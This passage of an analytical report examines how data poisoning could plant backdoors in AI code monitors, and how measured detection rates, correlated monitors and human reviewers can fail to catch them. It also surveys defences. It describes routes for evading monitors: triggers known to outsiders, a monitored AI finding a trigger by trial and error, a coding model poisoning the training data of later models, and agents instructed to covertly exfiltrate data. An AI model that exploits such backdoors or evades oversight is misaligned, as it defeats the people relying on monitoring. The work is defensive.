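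Anthropic acknowledges much of this for Opus 4.6, saying that it can't "definitively" rule out data poisoning and that it expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". However, the report excludes threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role, so it doesn't cover an outsider who exploits a poisoned monitor. Anthropic rated the risk it did assess as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its broader estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Neither rating is an estimate of the chance that someone has tampered with a monitor.

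Security engineers similarly distinguish confidentiality (keeping weights and data secret) from integrity (keeping them unaltered). Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, argues that the integrity of AI models has received too little attention. Some precautions protect both, such as Anthropic's requirement that a second employee approve access to model weights. Others, such as its limits on outgoing data, mainly prevent theft. Anthropic's security standard for weights at the time was not designed to stop nation-states, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

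Banerjee also suggests a direct test for tampering. A developer with a tamper-proof copy of the training data could run all of it through the finished model and look for misbehaviour, which might reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and for a code monitor, someone would also have to judge the code again, because the monitor's wrong verdicts would match the false labels in the data.

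### Who could exploit a poisoned monitor

To exploit the backdoor, an outsider who submits code has to know the trigger and which projects use the poisoned model. The person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, but may not know who adopted the model or whether later training weakened the backdoor. The experiments on defect detectors address this attacker most directly. Anthropic's risk report doesn't cover this case.

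Banerjee points out that an attacker has to choose between a trigger that works widely and one that stays hidden. A trigger that is common in ordinary code would work in many projects, but the monitor's developer would be more likely to come across it during testing. An obscure trigger is harder to find but works only where the attacker can place it. That is a serious obstacle if the monitor checks only code from a company's own AI agents, because an outsider may have no way to submit code to it.

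Banerjee also describes an accidental backdoor in a production model, xAI's Grok 4. Its training data included many posts from X by someone who publishes prompts for getting around safety rules, and a short reference to that person was enough to remove the model's safeguards. As evidence that public text can plant a working backdoor in a large commercial model, this case is better than a laboratory demonstration. But the backdoor made the model ignore its safety rules, which is different from making it approve flawed code.

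An outsider who can also influence the coding model doesn't need to submit code. They need to know the trigger and get the model to write it, such as by poisoning its training or hiding instructions in material it reads. Tong and colleagues tested this combination on judge models. Their threat model also includes a victim who downloads poisoned weights that add the trigger to everything the model writes, so the judge gives its output the lowest score. For a code monitor, the trigger would produce an approval instead. None of the experiments in the earlier sections paired a poisoned coding agent with a poisoned code monitor.

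Anthropic comes closest to discussing this kind of attack when it describes the limits of its safeguards. It says they may work less well against poisoning by a competent human adversary, because the poisoned data could include detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate. It adds that the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker didn't foresee.

The monitored AI could also exploit the backdoor for its own ends, but it would have to discover that the backdoor exists and what triggers it. Training on the same poisoned data might not be enough, since the backdoored models that Shen and colleagues studied couldn't reliably identify their own triggers without special training. A model that sees many of the monitor's verdicts might find a trigger by trial and error, though the monitor would flag its failed attempts.

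A coding model might also plant the backdoor itself if it helps prepare training data for later models. Anthropic's report lists this as one of eight pathways to catastrophic harm. Anthropic relies mainly on evidence that Opus 4.6 has no inclination to do this, and considers monitoring a moderate safeguard. Its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists the same pathway. In these reports, Anthropic gives the most attention to this kind of attacker, which the poisoning experiments didn't test.

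Anthropic also ran a few small tests of whether a model would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It found nothing concerning, although most of the grading was automatic. These tests measure a model's tendency to collude, and a model without that tendency could still have a backdoor.

### Why a high average detection rate says little about a backdoor

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 monitor for Claude Code caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks. That figure helps estimate how well the monitor would catch similar attacks, but, like an ordinary benchmark score, it provides almost no evidence about whether the monitor has a flaw that appears only when a specific trigger is present.

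Suppose a monitor catches a share *d* of ordinary flaws and a share *t* of flaws that carry the trigger. If the trigger appears in a share *q* of the test cases, the measured detection rate is (1 − *q*)*d* + *qt*. With *d* at 91%, *t* at 1% and *q* at one in 10,000, the measured rate is less than a hundredth of a percentage point below 91%. With no triggers in the test, it is exactly 91%. But the attacker chooses what to submit, so all of the attacker's flaws carry the trigger, and the monitor catches 1% of them.

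The difference grows when an attack takes several steps. If a monitor catches 91% of attempts and its misses are independent, three attempts all get through about 0.07% of the time. With a backdoor that works 99% of the time, all three get through about 97% of the time. This weakens one of Anthropic's main arguments, that even a handful of detected sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw or modify a model. The argument depends on each attempt adding a chance of detection, and a reliable trigger removes most of that chance.

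The 91% figure also covers only part of the monitoring system. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands, although it also examined earlier actions in the session. A second model then removed common false alarms, but Anthropic didn't test that filter or the system as a whole. An attacker who could poison the filter might not need to fool the supervisor.

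### Monitors that fail together

The obvious remedy is a second monitor, but how much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 40 of 1,000 flaws get past both. If the misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the joint rate is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, which is 12% when *ρ* is 0.5. Now suppose a company fine-tuned both monitors from the same poisoned base model, and the backdoor survived in both. Each monitor may then miss every flaw that contains the trigger, in which case 1,000 out of 1,000 such flaws get through. If the monitors' misses on ordinary flaws are independent, tests on those flaws would still show a joint miss rate of 4%.

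The backdoor may or may not survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor*, a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, but fine-tuning on honest code reviews might weaken it more.

Even without poisoning, different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. This result doesn't show how often two code monitors would miss the same problem. Two monitors giving yes-or-no verdicts always agree when both are wrong, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same change.

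Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, after adjusting for accuracy. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The tests used general knowledge questions rather than code, but if the same bias affects code review, a monitor would be more lenient toward a coding model similar to itself.

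Anthropic's report argues that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with the older model to inform expectations about the newer one. That similarity supports the case against hidden goals, but it also means that poisoned data common to both training runs could affect both the coding model and its monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which filtered the supervisor's alarms, also came from Anthropic.

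Diversity among AI-written programs can still help when their errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, which the team ran on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

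In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

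The closest evidence on reviewing comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which tested reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written work containing 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the work and one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, together found 56.7% of the errors, while two separate reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model.

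Only ten of Song's 30 pieces were code, and the original model did best on those. The study's review records also have gaps, and Song excluded one set of reviews because the reviewer's findings might have been edited after the model produced them. The study modestly supports mixing models, but it involved no poisoning.

A monitor from another developer should help more against a backdoor than against ordinary errors, because both models may miss the same difficult flaw but are less likely to have learned the same secret cue. But developers train on much of the same public text, so an attacker who poisons that text may affect more than one developer's models. A company should therefore count how many separately trained base models its monitors use rather than how many monitors it runs. Copilot's eight-reviewer tier, for example, uses at most three such models.

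### Whether people act on a warning

People are usually the next check. Researchers at Northeastern University tested how well 107 developers could detect sabotage by a coding agent, according to the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* Each developer spent five hours building an online shop with one of four coding agents. The researchers had instructed the agents to secretly add code that sent synthetic personal data to an outside address. Most participants had a security-related background.

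Of the 88 sessions without a monitor, 83 (94%) ended with the malicious code committed to the project. In the other 19 sessions, an AI monitor showed the developer security warnings. It flagged the sabotage in 16 of these, but in nine of the 16 the developer merged the malicious code anyway. Including the three sessions without a correct warning, the code ended up in the project in 12 of the 19 monitored sessions (63%).

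Nine of the 16 developers overrode a correct warning, but the sample is too small for a precise rate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. The study also covered only one application and one kind of attack. Still, a correct warning was clearly not always enough to stop a developer. Six of the nine had barely reviewed the code. Others asked the agent about something suspicious and accepted a plausible explanation, such as a claim that the code collected internal usage data.

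The monitor in this study was not poisoned. A poisoned monitor would give no warning, so the sessions without a monitor are a better guide to what would happen with one. The result could be even worse if a "safe" verdict made developers less careful, but the study didn't test that. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, 2026) reports signs that developers may become less vigilant when they work with coding agents.

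Anthropic has seen similar behaviour among its own employees. Claude Code usually asks the user to approve commands that aren't on a list of allowed ones, but this review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic attributes this to users becoming less careful because almost none of these commands are malicious. Most users also approve code changes automatically. Anthropic still requires a separate human review before code enters its shared codebases, and a reviewer who isn't in the middle of building something may read more carefully than the developers in the experiment did.

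Only 9% of the developers in the Northeastern study preferred a monitor that just flags problems, while 70% wanted it to propose a fix and wait for approval, and 19% wanted it to remove the harmful code and tell them afterwards. Either of the last two designs might stop people from dismissing correct warnings, but neither would help against a backdoor that keeps the monitor from detecting the problem.

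### Checks that don't depend on the monitor

Tests run the code, and static analysis applies fixed rules to it, so a cue that a language model learned in training affects neither. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), none of five AI reviewers found anything in 19 of 150 code samples. Four of the five also missed every performance problem, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that static analysis is still necessary for these. One of the three researchers works for a company that sells AI code review, and most of the samples were artificial, but the result agrees with the other evidence that models share blind spots.

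Passing tests is weak evidence of safety if the tests check only whether the program works. In the Northeastern study, developers had to pass automated tests on each of five tasks, and many took a pass as a sign that the code was sound. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) also cites research in which AI-written tests repeated the errors of the model that wrote them, so a coding model's own tests are not an independent check on its code.

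A better test enforces a rule that applies regardless of a change's purpose. For example, when Anthropic changes its infrastructure, automatic tests can check that machines that shouldn't exchange network traffic still can't. Such a test would stop one kind of sabotage even if every monitor approved it, but it wouldn't stop a harmful change that breaks no written rule.

A company can test whether a monitor has stopped working or become worse by adding known flaws to code changes and counting how many the monitor catches. Anthropic did something similar when it edited five records of real coding sessions to include sabotage, and its supervisor caught all five. But like any average detection rate, the result can miss a backdoor, because a planted flaw can expose one only if the code around it contains the trigger. Copies of real submissions have at least some chance of containing the trigger,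 while code the company wrote for the test has almost none.

Human review of a random sample of changes can catch triggered flaws even if nobody knows the trigger, as long as the sample includes changes the monitor approved. Suppose people carefully read a random 5% of approved changes and notice half of the flaws in them. They would have a 2.5% chance of catching a single triggered flaw, about a 22% chance of catching at least one of ten, and about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 100. Random sampling therefore helps against an attacker who uses a backdoor repeatedly, but it offers little protection against one who needs to use it only once.

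Auditing only the sessions that a monitor flags would miss any attack that a backdoored monitor lets through. In Anthropic's process, a supervisor model flagged sessions, a second model filtered them, and a researcher read about 20 of the remaining transcripts a week, along with AI-written summaries. A session that a backdoored supervisor passed would not reach the researcher by that route. Anthropic did better when it checked the models that score its training runs and safety tests, because it chose a substantial minority of the transcripts it read by random sampling or other methods that didn't depend on those models' scores.

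The remaining safeguard is to limit what the AI reviewer can approve on its own. The newsletter recommends that a person always sign off on a short list of changes, including new outbound network connections, new dependencies (outside code that a program relies on) and edits to login or payment code. The rule on network connections would have covered the attack in the experiment. The study did not test this advice, but checking a short list is more realistic than asking people to read everything carefully.

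Such limits work only if something other than the monitor enforces them. A fixed rule that sends every change in a payment folder to a human reviewer applies regardless of the monitor's output. If the monitor classifies which changes are low-risk, as the language model in Meta's RADAR partly does, a backdoor could make it label a dangerous change low-risk. RADAR's fixed rules for sensitive areas don't have this weakness.

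The monitor's authority matters just as much. At Anthropic, the AI review of code changes was advisory and ran alongside mandatory human review, so a backdoor in the AI reviewer would have removed a warning but left the human review in place. The harm is similarly limited if a monitor can block changes but not approve them, because a false "safe" verdict doesn't cancel any other requirement. If the monitor's approval replaces a person's, the same false verdict removes both the AI check and the human one.
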